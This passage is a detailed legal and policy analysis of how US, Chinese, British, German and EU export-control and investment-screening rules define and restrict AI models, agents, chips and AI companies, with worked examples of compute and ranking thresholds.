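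Anthropic's eventual remedy was to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company could apply the filter to all users at once because it still held the weights and ran the only service. Licensing every foreign customer would have been slower and would not have changed what Fable 5 could do for criminals inside the United States.

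The order also affected OpenAI, which it did not name. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to officials and expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

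A customer challenged the order in court before Lutnick withdrew it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. Legion also argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

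No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. The letter's withdrawal a week later gave the government grounds to argue that the case is moot, though Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to issue it again. For now, that letter is the only official support for treating use of a model as an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering giving BIS this power. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the acts that BIS can regulate under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers inside a country. BIS could then issue licences for remote access and penalize people who went without them.

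The power would allow existing controls to extend to remote access only after a determination that using the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The definition of remote access is broad, though, and includes negligent access.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026) that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". This is good evidence of how the House understood the law in January but weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

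The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. On 25 June, during the Fable shutdown, the campaign group FDD Action urged Congress, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), to pass the bill. The Senate does not appear to have acted since, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

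The bill's supporters have talked mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, but its wording covers any item under the 2018 Act. If such a law had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could have answered the objection that use is not export. Officials would still have had to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR, and to identify the existing control they were extending to remote use.

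### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on chips without waiting for the Senate. American rules already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 (described by Crowell & Moring). But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from someone else's data centre. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

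The rule, which took effect on 19 November, added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section applies to chips that the exporter knows a data centre will use to supply "significant" computing power to companies based or ultimately owned in China and the other listed places. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

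Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. A data centre would reach the limit with about 750 of them. Suppose a Chinese company rents all 750 to train a model, and each chip runs 40% of the time, performing 10^15 operations a second at the precision used for training. Together the chips would average 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The company would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

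BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites that share resources and balance their workloads. The limit applies even if the chips are a small part of a foreign-made server. Data centres that already supplied this much computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how it adds up sites, and calls some of the agency's statements about past deployments contestable.

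The legal design is more cautious than the June order. BIS kept the chip as the controlled item and made the licence depend on what the data centre does with it. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, which would have contradicted its 2009 opinion. If a data centre later switches to a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the switch as a transfer of the chips within the data centre's country.

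The rule is also easier to follow. A data centre operator that rents out hundreds of advanced chips usually knows which company is paying and can look up its parent. It does not have to check the nationality of everyone who types a question. Under this rule, a Chinese engineer at a French company can use the company's rented chips, while a Chinese company's office in Paris counts as Chinese.

Section 744.24 covers chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not name AI models or their weights, and the same rule removed the weights entry from the control list. The section therefore restricts a data centre in Malaysia that rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese company to train a model, but not a Chinese company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. A company in Shanghai that sends questions to an American model is buying answers rather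 than renting chips, so the rule probably does not apply. It is less clear whether the rule applies to an American developer that sets aside a thousand chips to answer one Chinese customer's questions, because it covers computing supplied "to or for" such companies. If BIS applied it there, the limit would depend on how many chips served the customer, regardless of what the model could do.

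## China's draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would restrict the technology inside the strongest Chinese models but let foreigners keep using those models over a network. This is roughly the reverse of the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. The draft is not yet law, but a duty to register exports of the same technology took effect the day the draft was published. Both measures extend China's technology catalogue, which the government first used against an algorithm in 2020, when American companies were trying to buy TikTok.

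### Two export systems

China has two sets of laws on exporting technology, which JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, separates by purpose. The Export Control Law of 2020 and its list of dual-use items deal with security, and are the closest Chinese equivalent to the EAR. The technology catalogue falls under general foreign trade law. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies by lawyers at Han Kun, describes the two systems as parallel but not fully overlapping.

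CISTEC traces the catalogue to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, when the country accepted open trade as the rule and listed the technologies it wanted to hold back. Security was not the original purpose, but the ministries added many security-related technologies in 2020. In 2023 they cut the list from 164 entries to 134, a trend the October draft reverses. Lawyers at Han Kun had welcomed the 2023 cut as good news for internet and AI companies expanding abroad.

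The catalogue divides technologies into "prohibited" and "restricted". Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the July 2025 edition. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent and may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer until it has one, so officials can stop a deal before the two sides have agreed a price. The exporter applies for the licence itself after signing the contract.

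The 2023 edition, reproduced by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department, gives broad grounds for prohibiting a technology, including national security, the public interest, public morals, health and the environment. The ministries can also list a technology by name without tying it to a product, so they avoid the difficulty the Commerce Department had with its June letter to Anthropic, which identified no such product.

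### The recommendation algorithm and TikTok

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while bidders were negotiating, the two ministries added personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted list. TikTok uses this technology to choose the next video for each viewer.

Under the new rule, a buyer could no longer be sure of getting the recommendation system that kept people watching along with TikTok's American users, brand and servers, though the ministries did not name ByteDance or prohibit a sale. ByteDance said it would comply. In March 2023, when the US government was again pressing for a sale, China's commerce ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need approval.

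In the deal that closed in January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it. The catalogue was only one reason this took more than five years. American courts blocked some of Trump's measures in 2020, and the Biden administration later revoked them. Still, the entry gave Beijing a say over the algorithm, the part of TikTok that buyers most wanted. Licensing a restricted technology abroad is also an export, so Beijing had a say over the licensing deal too.

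The entry defined the item by its function, so it applied regardless of how well a company's system recommended videos. It could cover the trained model, the code and the method. In 2026, the ministries were more specific about large AI models.

### Three tests for a large model

The draft, Announcement No. 48 of China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), proposes 40 technologies for the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

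For large models, the restricted technology consists of the weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture and optimisation methods. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists three tests from the annex. A model has to meet only one of them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
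- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world at the time of export.

Separate entries cover models trained on certain sensitive Chinese data.

The Chinese entry is much wider than the former American entry, ECCN 4E091, which covered only weights. It combines an artifact definition with a know-how definition, so a company that keeps its weights at home could still need a licence to explain to a foreign partner how it trained them. It is less clear how the entry treats a method used on several models. Suppose the company developed an optimisation method on a small, unrestricted model and later used the method to train a model with three trillion parameters. Under the EAR, the method's status would depend on whether it was peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. Neither Rong nor the ministry's public explanation mentions a similar rule, and without one a company might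 have to treat ordinary engineering as restricted because it was also useful on a large model.

The tests for compute and size cover different models. Many developers build large models from sections called experts, only a few of which process each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model that has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model is over the size limit. A model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 100 trillion tokens, which puts it over the compute threshold at a tenth of the size limit.

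A developer can avoid the size test quite easily by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters or by removing the experts that contribute least. This might reduce performance somewhat, but the model would then be controlled only if it still ranked among the ten best.

According to Rong, three Chinese models exceed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3 from Moonshot, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba and ERNIE 5.0 from Baidu. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and was the largest open model in the world at its release in July, as People's Daily Online (2026) reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and Rong treats only ERNIE 5.0 of these four models as fully closed. The draft would therefore have little immediate effect on finished models. It would matter more for the unpublished methods behind them and for unreleased models.

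### A ranking as a legal test

The ranking test makes a file's status depend on what other companies do. Suppose a company in Shanghai has a closed model with 800 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, that ranks ninth in the world. It wants to install the weights on the servers of a bank in Jakarta and needs a licence. While it waits, two American companies release better models and the Shanghai model drops to eleventh. The company no longer needs the licence, although its model has not changed.

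The scope of ECCN 4E091 also changed as other companies progressed, but only when somebody published an open model that anyone could use instead. The two American models in this example could be closed, or available only to approved customers, and the bank in Jakarta might have no other way to get weights as good as those from Shanghai.

A model can also become controlled without improving. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. If both had been in a top ten that counted only available models, the models in eleventh and twelfth place would have moved up and immediately become controlled. A company with a five-year contract to supply updates to a foreign customer would have to check the ranking before each delivery, and might need a licence partway through the contract.

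All this assumes that everyone knows the ranking. Public leaderboards test different skills and often rank models differently. They also differ in how they treat versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model, and it isn't obvious whether they should take one place or two. If each version counts, a developer could release several variants of its newest model to push its older ones down the ranking and out of the restrictions. A model that a company has kept for its own staff has no public rank, even if it is the best in the country, so officials would have to test it themselves or guess where it ranks.

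In answers that Xinhua published with the draft, the commerce ministry's spokesperson (2026) called the scope "clear, precise and limited" and said that most of the entries have specific technical indicators. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise predicts more clearly defined restrictions for companies expanding abroad. The tests of compute and size are clear, since a developer can apply them using its own records, but the ranking test is not clear unless the ministry says whose ranking counts. Publishing an official list of ten models every quarter would solve most of the practical problems, though a model's status could still change when its abilities had not.

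Like other relative thresholds, the ranking protects a lead better than it contains dangerous abilities. It covers more Chinese models when China is ahead and none when foreign companies hold all ten places, without the ministry ever having to revise a number.

### Agents, clusters and chips

The draft also lists agents, which are systems that use a model to plan a task and carry it out with other software. In Rong's account, the ministries would restrict an agent technology that meets any one of these three tests:

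| Ability | Level at which the technology becomes restricted |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and succeeds at 90% of the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent takes, with 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

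Most of these percentages mean little without a set of test tasks. The same agent might complete 95% of the steps in booking a trip and 40% of those in repairing a database. The planning threshold is also less demanding than it sounds. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its steps and the failures are independent, it will finish a 20-step chain without an error only about 12% of the time.

The number of tools is easy to measure but also easy to change. A company could ship its product with 199 tools and let the customer add the rest. More seriously, an agent's success rate depends on the model it uses. A company could export agent software with a weak model that keeps it below every threshold, and the customer could then connect it to a stronger model over an API. The same software would then perform at the restricted level.

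Another set of conditions seems to describe military systems, and an agent technology must meet all of them. It must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once. It must also make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beat 90% of people on a standard game benchmark. Rong notes that companies such as Tencent and NetEase have game-playing systems that do better than this in *Honor of Kings* or *StarCraft II*. Exporting the games would remain legal, but exporting the decision-making technology behind them might need a licence.

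The ministries would prohibit the export of high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The definition depends partly on the intended user, so an equally capable agent that schedules deliveries for a supermarket could be restricted rather than prohibited.

The entries on computing clusters come closest to the know-how that the American list leaves out. They cover technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips, including technology for connecting the chips at high speed, scheduling communication, using different kinds of chip together, and keeping a training run going when parts fail. Rong expects a Chinese company to need a licence before selling a complete computing centre of this size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or before handing over the source code of the software that manages one.

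The draft covers chip designs but not finished chips. Rong considers the threshold rather low, because the criteria include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, and 14 nanometres is well behind the most advanced. A foreign company could still buy a Chinese AI chip, but a foreign partner in a joint venture could not obtain the chip's design without a licence.

### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

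Two of the AI entries name dangerous functions. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could also endanger other countries if non-state groups obtained it.

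The difference in treatment is sensible. Defenders must find flaws before they can repair them, so a licence leaves room for legitimate sales. There is much less reason to export a system that keeps rewriting a virus to evade antivirus software. The Wassenaar members, who do not include China, chose a milder control on tools for generating intrusion software. Their governments can license such exports, whereas a Chinese exporter would not be able to apply for a licence.

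But one system often does both jobs. A general-purpose model may now find a flaw, write the exploit and write the repair in one conversation. Bratus and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2014 about specialised tools for writing exploits.

If the prohibition covered every model that can write malicious code, Chinese companies could hardly export any strong programming model. That would contradict the spokesperson's assurance that the great majority of AI technology can still be exported freely. The ministries more likely mean purpose-built systems. A general-purpose model that is better at hacking would then fall outside the prohibition and be controlled, if at all, on the basis of its compute, size, rank or training data. ECCN 4D004 probably doesn't cover such a model either.

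### Where use ends and export begins

The spokesperson said that a large model counts as exported when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside the country. The control therefore covers a company that installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not one that offers the model through an API, an app, a website or rented online software. If the servers belong to the company's own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to manage, an automatic licence may be available. The ministry describes this as close to filing the form and exporting at once.

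This line is far easier to follow than the one Lutnick drew in June. An API provider doesn't have to ask where its users come from, because no weights leave its servers. For the same reason, the rule doesn't restrict a foreign user who asks a Chinese model to find flaws in a hospital's network or collects enough answers to train another model.

The spokesperson also exempted "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, which does not follow from the principle. A phone maker in India that installs a compact version of a Chinese model receives the model's weights, which have therefore left China. The ministry presumably thinks that a version small enough for a phone reveals little about the technology, but the spokesperson gave no size limit. BIS was stricter in 2025, when it kept weights under control after quantization.

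The principle may also leave out models that Chinese companies train abroad. If a company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model there, the weights are never in China, so they don't leave it. The company probably did send its training methods out of China, which could need a licence. The ministry's explanation contains nothing like the American foreign-direct-product rule for weights trained abroad.

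### One model, before and after release

Take the model with 2.5 trillion parameters again and suppose that a company in Beijing has just finished training it. The model meets the size test, so its compute and rank make no difference. If the draft became law unchanged, the company's obligations would depend on what it did next:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sends the unpublished weights to a partner in Singapore | Needs a licence |
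| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Can get an automatic licence |
| Helps the partner run the published weights | No licence for the weights themselves |
| Sends the partner its unpublished training code | Still needs a licence |
| Keeps the weights in Beijing and sells API access | No licence |
| Sells API access from its own data centre in Singapore | Needs a licence for moving the weights, possibly an automatic one |

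The most striking difference is between the first two rows. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that models already released would be outside the controls and that future open releases could receive automatic licences. The company would therefore face a full review to give one partner a private copy, but almost no review to release the weights openly, after which that partner could download them.

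After the release, the training code, the unpublished checkpoints and the methods that made the training work would stay restricted, because only the parts that are public fall outside the catalogue. If the company trained an improved version and kept it closed, the new weights would need a licence as well.

### Reasons and criticism

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It says the AI entries are meant to keep the technology under human control, prevent misuse and encourage open cooperation. It also says it consulted leading companies first. This is consistent with TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report that the ministry was already discussing such controls with AI and chip firms in July.

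Chinese commentators have been more open about the commercial motive. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that an up-to-date catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. Cui also noted that the United States, the EU, Japan and others manage technology exports. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted in the article, defended the AI entries as a way to prevent proliferation. Rong sees the draft as the start of a phase in Chinese AI policy that puts "technological sovereignty" first.

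The draft reflects both safety concerns and a wish to protect China's AI industry. The ban on malicious-code technology is clearly a safety measure. But the ministries would also restrict chip designs and technology for managing large clusters, which matter mainly to competitors. The automatic licence for open release is difficult to explain if the aim is to keep a model's dangerous abilities from spreading. It makes more sense if China wants foreigners to build on its open models but doesn't want a rival to buy a laboratory's unpublished methods.

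Outside China, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition with Washington, although the ministry says it is not targeting anyone. The two governments had recently agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile that truce was and that the United States might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the same report, Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics cautioned that an export control is usually not a ban.

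Some of the harshest criticism of the catalogue comes from Chinese researchers. According to a summary of their work on the website Personal Learnings, they call its management "weak" and the system opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. They propose a framework, modelled on American practice, in which a technology would have to pass three tests before it is listed. The October draft addresses part of their criticism by publishing numerical thresholds, but its ranking gives officials more discretion unless they explain how they will calculate it.

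### The registration duty already in force

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. The previous large revision took almost a year, from a draft in December 2022 to the final text in December 2023. Han Kun's lawyers noted that the final version was shorter, with some of its new high-technology entries narrowed after comments from industry. The thresholds in the current draft could therefore still change.

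Until a final version takes effect, Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register on a government website before they export any of the 40 technologies. The requirement began on 16 October and covers exports that were already under way on that date. The Ministry of Commerce asks who is sending and receiving the technology, which country it is going to, what it is for and roughly how much it is worth. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the uncertainty about rankings already affects them.

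Registration differs from a licence because the announcement describes no approval that a company has to wait for. The same duty applies to technologies that the draft would restrict and those it would prohibit, so a company could in principle register and then export a technology before it is banned, unless another law stops it. The government would still know about the deal in advance. The ministry can also order registration in cases outside the general categories.

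On a literal reading, the Beijing company should register before it openly releases its model during this interim period. The announcement excludes technology that is already public, but the model is not public until it is released. An open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad requires registration. The company might struggle to complete the form, which asks for the recipient and the country.

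The duty also applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, or when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party. A foreign investor could trigger it by buying control of a Chinese laboratory, even if all the engineers and files stayed in Beijing. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm quoted by China Money Network, warned that the requirement goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. In April, the government had already ordered Meta to undo one such deal, its purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents.

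## Investment screening and the company as the controlled object

When China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, it restricted a deal rather than an item. Such a deal transfers a business, with its staff, contracts, computers and plans. Investment laws therefore define AI to specify which companies they cover. Officials can identify a company more easily than a capability, but almost every company now uses AI somewhere, so a loose definition could cover most of the economy.

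### The American outbound rule

Since 2 January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in certain Chinese companies. Treasury focused on investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Besides providing money, an experienced investor may introduce customers, help recruit managers and lend a young company its reputation. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

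Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The term also covers any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly by using such a system. The definition therefore includes a spam filter and also an e-mail program that contains one.

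The rule narrows this class by requiring that the company "develop" the system. Much as in the EAR, "develop" covers any stage before serial production. A company that builds on someone else's model counts only if it designs or substantively modifies that model. A Chinese insurer that puts an unmodified chatbot on its website is therefore outside the rule. A company that fine-tunes a model strictly for its own staff is also outside the rule, unless the purpose is military work, government intelligence, mass surveillance, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.

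The system must also meet one of these criteria:

| Criterion | Investor must notify Treasury | Investment prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed for such a use, among others | Designed exclusively for such a use, or the developer intends it |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | The developer intends such a use | Not on this ground alone |
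| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, with mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |

Investment in a company on certain government blacklists, such as BIS's Entity List, is prohibited if the company does any of the activities in the table.

The threshold for notification is low enough that a model with 7 billion parameters crosses it after training on about 2.5 trillion tokens. The threshold for biological data is ten times lower than the general threshold for a ban, presumably because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help design a pathogen while still much smaller than a large language model. Evo 2, an American model of DNA released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of sequence, which comes to roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations.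 Americans could not invest in a Chinese company that developed its equivalent, but they could invest in one that had used the same compute on ordinary text, provided they notified Treasury. The biological threshold applies only if the training data are "primarily" sequences, so a company could add a large protein collection to a model trained mostly on text and still be subject to the higher general threshold.

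Part 850 lacks the detailed counting rules of ECCN 4E091. Suppose a small company in Shenzhen downloads Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars and sells the result to hospitals. Read literally, the rule bans American investment in the company because it has substantively modified a system trained above the threshold. Under 4E091, only the extra training would have counted. The product is about as capable as the model underneath it, and Treasury could defend the ban on that ground. But the threshold then measures almost nothing about the company's own skill, which is what an investor would be paying to develop.

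Part 850 also defines a company's nationality. It covers companies that are incorporated or headquartered in China, have their principal place of business there, or are at least half owned by Chinese persons. A company elsewhere can also qualify through its finances. For example, a French firm is a "covered foreign person" if it holds shares in a covered AI developer in Shanghai and spends more than half its operating budget there.

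Investors have to find all this out themselves. The law treats them as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed, so they should ask about training compute and intended customers, get the answers written into the contract, and treat evasive replies as a warning. If the deal only requires notification, they can file up to 30 days after closing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury does not review deals case by case. In about 21 months, Treasury received roughly 100 notifications covering both chips and AI, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That could mean the rule deterred investors or that they had already lost interest in China. Treasury was also watching for deals that investors should have reported and did not.

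### Treasury's proposal to drop the thresholds

On 18 December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. It also lets Treasury publish a list of covered foreign persons, according to the law firm Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). A good list would spare investors much of the work of identifying those persons themselves.

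None of this applies until Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027. It published a proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Part 850 stays in force in the meantime, and the new rules would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

Treasury's proposal would ban American investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", meaning any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) notes that investors would lose the option of simply reporting a deal. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that Treasury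 dropped the compute thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. The new definition includes agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

Part 850's definition was very broad, but its criteria excluded most companies. Without those criteria, much more depends on the meaning of "develop". The present rule does not cover a Chinese manufacturer that trains a tiny model to predict mildew in greenhouses. Under the proposal, an American fund probably could not buy a stake in that company unless an exception applied. Wiseman and Tang report that the main exceptions are for investments of up to $50,000 and for many financial investments, including stock purchases.

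A flat ban is defensible. An investor would no longer need to find out how much computation a company used in training, which the company may want to hide, and a developer could not remain eligible for American investment by limiting a training run to 9 × 10^24 operations. A threshold also measures the models a company has already trained, although investment pays for future ones. A laboratory that has never trained a large model may be raising money to train its first.

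But a ban this broad would also stop Americans from investing in many companies with no plausible military importance. Treasury could have kept the notification requirement for investments in smaller developers and used the reports to learn which of those companies mattered. Rhodium Group expected Treasury to start with notification for biotechnology, which the proposal newly covers, but Treasury proposed prohibitions from the start there too.

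### Inward screening in Britain, Germany and the EU

Governments that screen foreign purchases of domestic companies can define AI more loosely, because a company that meets the definition usually faces a review rather than a ban. Officials can then clear a greenhouse manufacturer and examine a laboratory more closely.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company active in any of 17 sensitive sectors. A deal completed without approval is void. The 2021 AI schedule defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way meant to approximate human cognition, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The schedule covers a company only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things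 that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The government consulted in July 2025 on updating the schedules, including the one for AI.

Germany's drafters looked at harmful uses instead. In 2021 they added AI to section 55a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, which lists activities that make a company sensitive. The entry covers companies that develop or produce goods, including software, that use AI to solve practical problems and can optimise their own algorithms. It must also be possible to use the goods to do at least one of the following automatically:

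- carry out cyberattacks
- imitate people in order to spread targeted disinformation
- analyse speech or identify people remotely by their biometric features, for surveillance that could serve internal repression
- analyse data on people's movements, locations or communications for the same kind of surveillance

A buyer from outside the EU and its associated European free-trade states must notify the German economy ministry before acquiring 20% or more of the voting rights in such a company.

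The German entry is a capability definition, since it depends on what the product can be used for, whatever its maker intended. It suits general-purpose models better than most export entries do, because nobody has to show that the developer specially designed the model for an attack. It may cover too many of them, since practically any good language model can imitate a person. But the product must also be able to optimise its own algorithms, which may let some developers avoid the entry. Many models keep the same weights after training until their developer changes them, and a lawyer could argue that such a model does not do this.

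The EU's 2019 screening regulation named AI among the technologies that member states could consider when screening investments, but did not define it or require them to screen anything. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a revision that requires every member state to screen investments in a common minimum set of sectors, including AI. The revision also covers purchases by foreign-controlled EU companies. The Commission's original proposal had described AI by fields such as computer vision, language processing and object recognition, whereas the British list describes it by purpose and the German list by harm. National governments still make the final decision on each deal, so they may decide similar cases differently.

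The definitions differ most clearly when applied to the same companies. The last column assumes a Chinese company and an American investor.

| What the company develops | British AI schedule | German AI entry | Part 850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for a state surveillance agency | Covered | Covered if it can optimise itself | Investment prohibited |
| Warehouse robots that use AI | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Notification |
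| A general chatbot trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Depends on its purposes | Arguably covered | Notification |
| A DNA model trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Investment prohibited |

Britain has a separate schedule for synthetic biology, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. It still shows that "AI company" has no settled legal meaning, even among governments with similar concerns.

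### How a missing export entry narrows American screening

The United States defines sensitive companies partly by using its export-control lists. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. It can review smaller stakes only if the business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions.

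"Critical technologies" are mostly items on other lists. They include arms, certain nuclear items and many entries on the Commerce Control List, but not EAR99 items. Investors generally have to file with CFIUS before investing if the company would need a licence to export its critical technology to them.

A Brazilian fund might want 8% of an American AI laboratory and an observer's seat on its board. While ECCN 4E091 was on the list, a closed model above the threshold made the laboratory a critical-technology company. The fund legally had to file with CFIUS because exporting the weights to Brazil required a licence, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the entry. Since November 2026, the weights have not had that effect. Unless the laboratory has another listed technology, such as an advanced chip design, or holds enough sensitive personal data, CFIUS may have no power to review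 the deal. If the fund wanted to buy the whole laboratory, CFIUS could still review the purchase and advise the president to block it.

Export controls can also widen the reach of investment screening. The definition of critical technologies includes emerging technologies controlled under section 4817 of title 50, which was one of the two grounds for the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were therefore arguably critical technologies while that letter was in force, and a foreign investor could have been required to file because of a letter it had no right to see.

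Using the export lists saves Congress from writing a second definition and keeps the two systems consistent. But it also lets BIS narrow investment screening through a rule written for another purpose, as it did in November with its rule on remote access to chips.

### Manus

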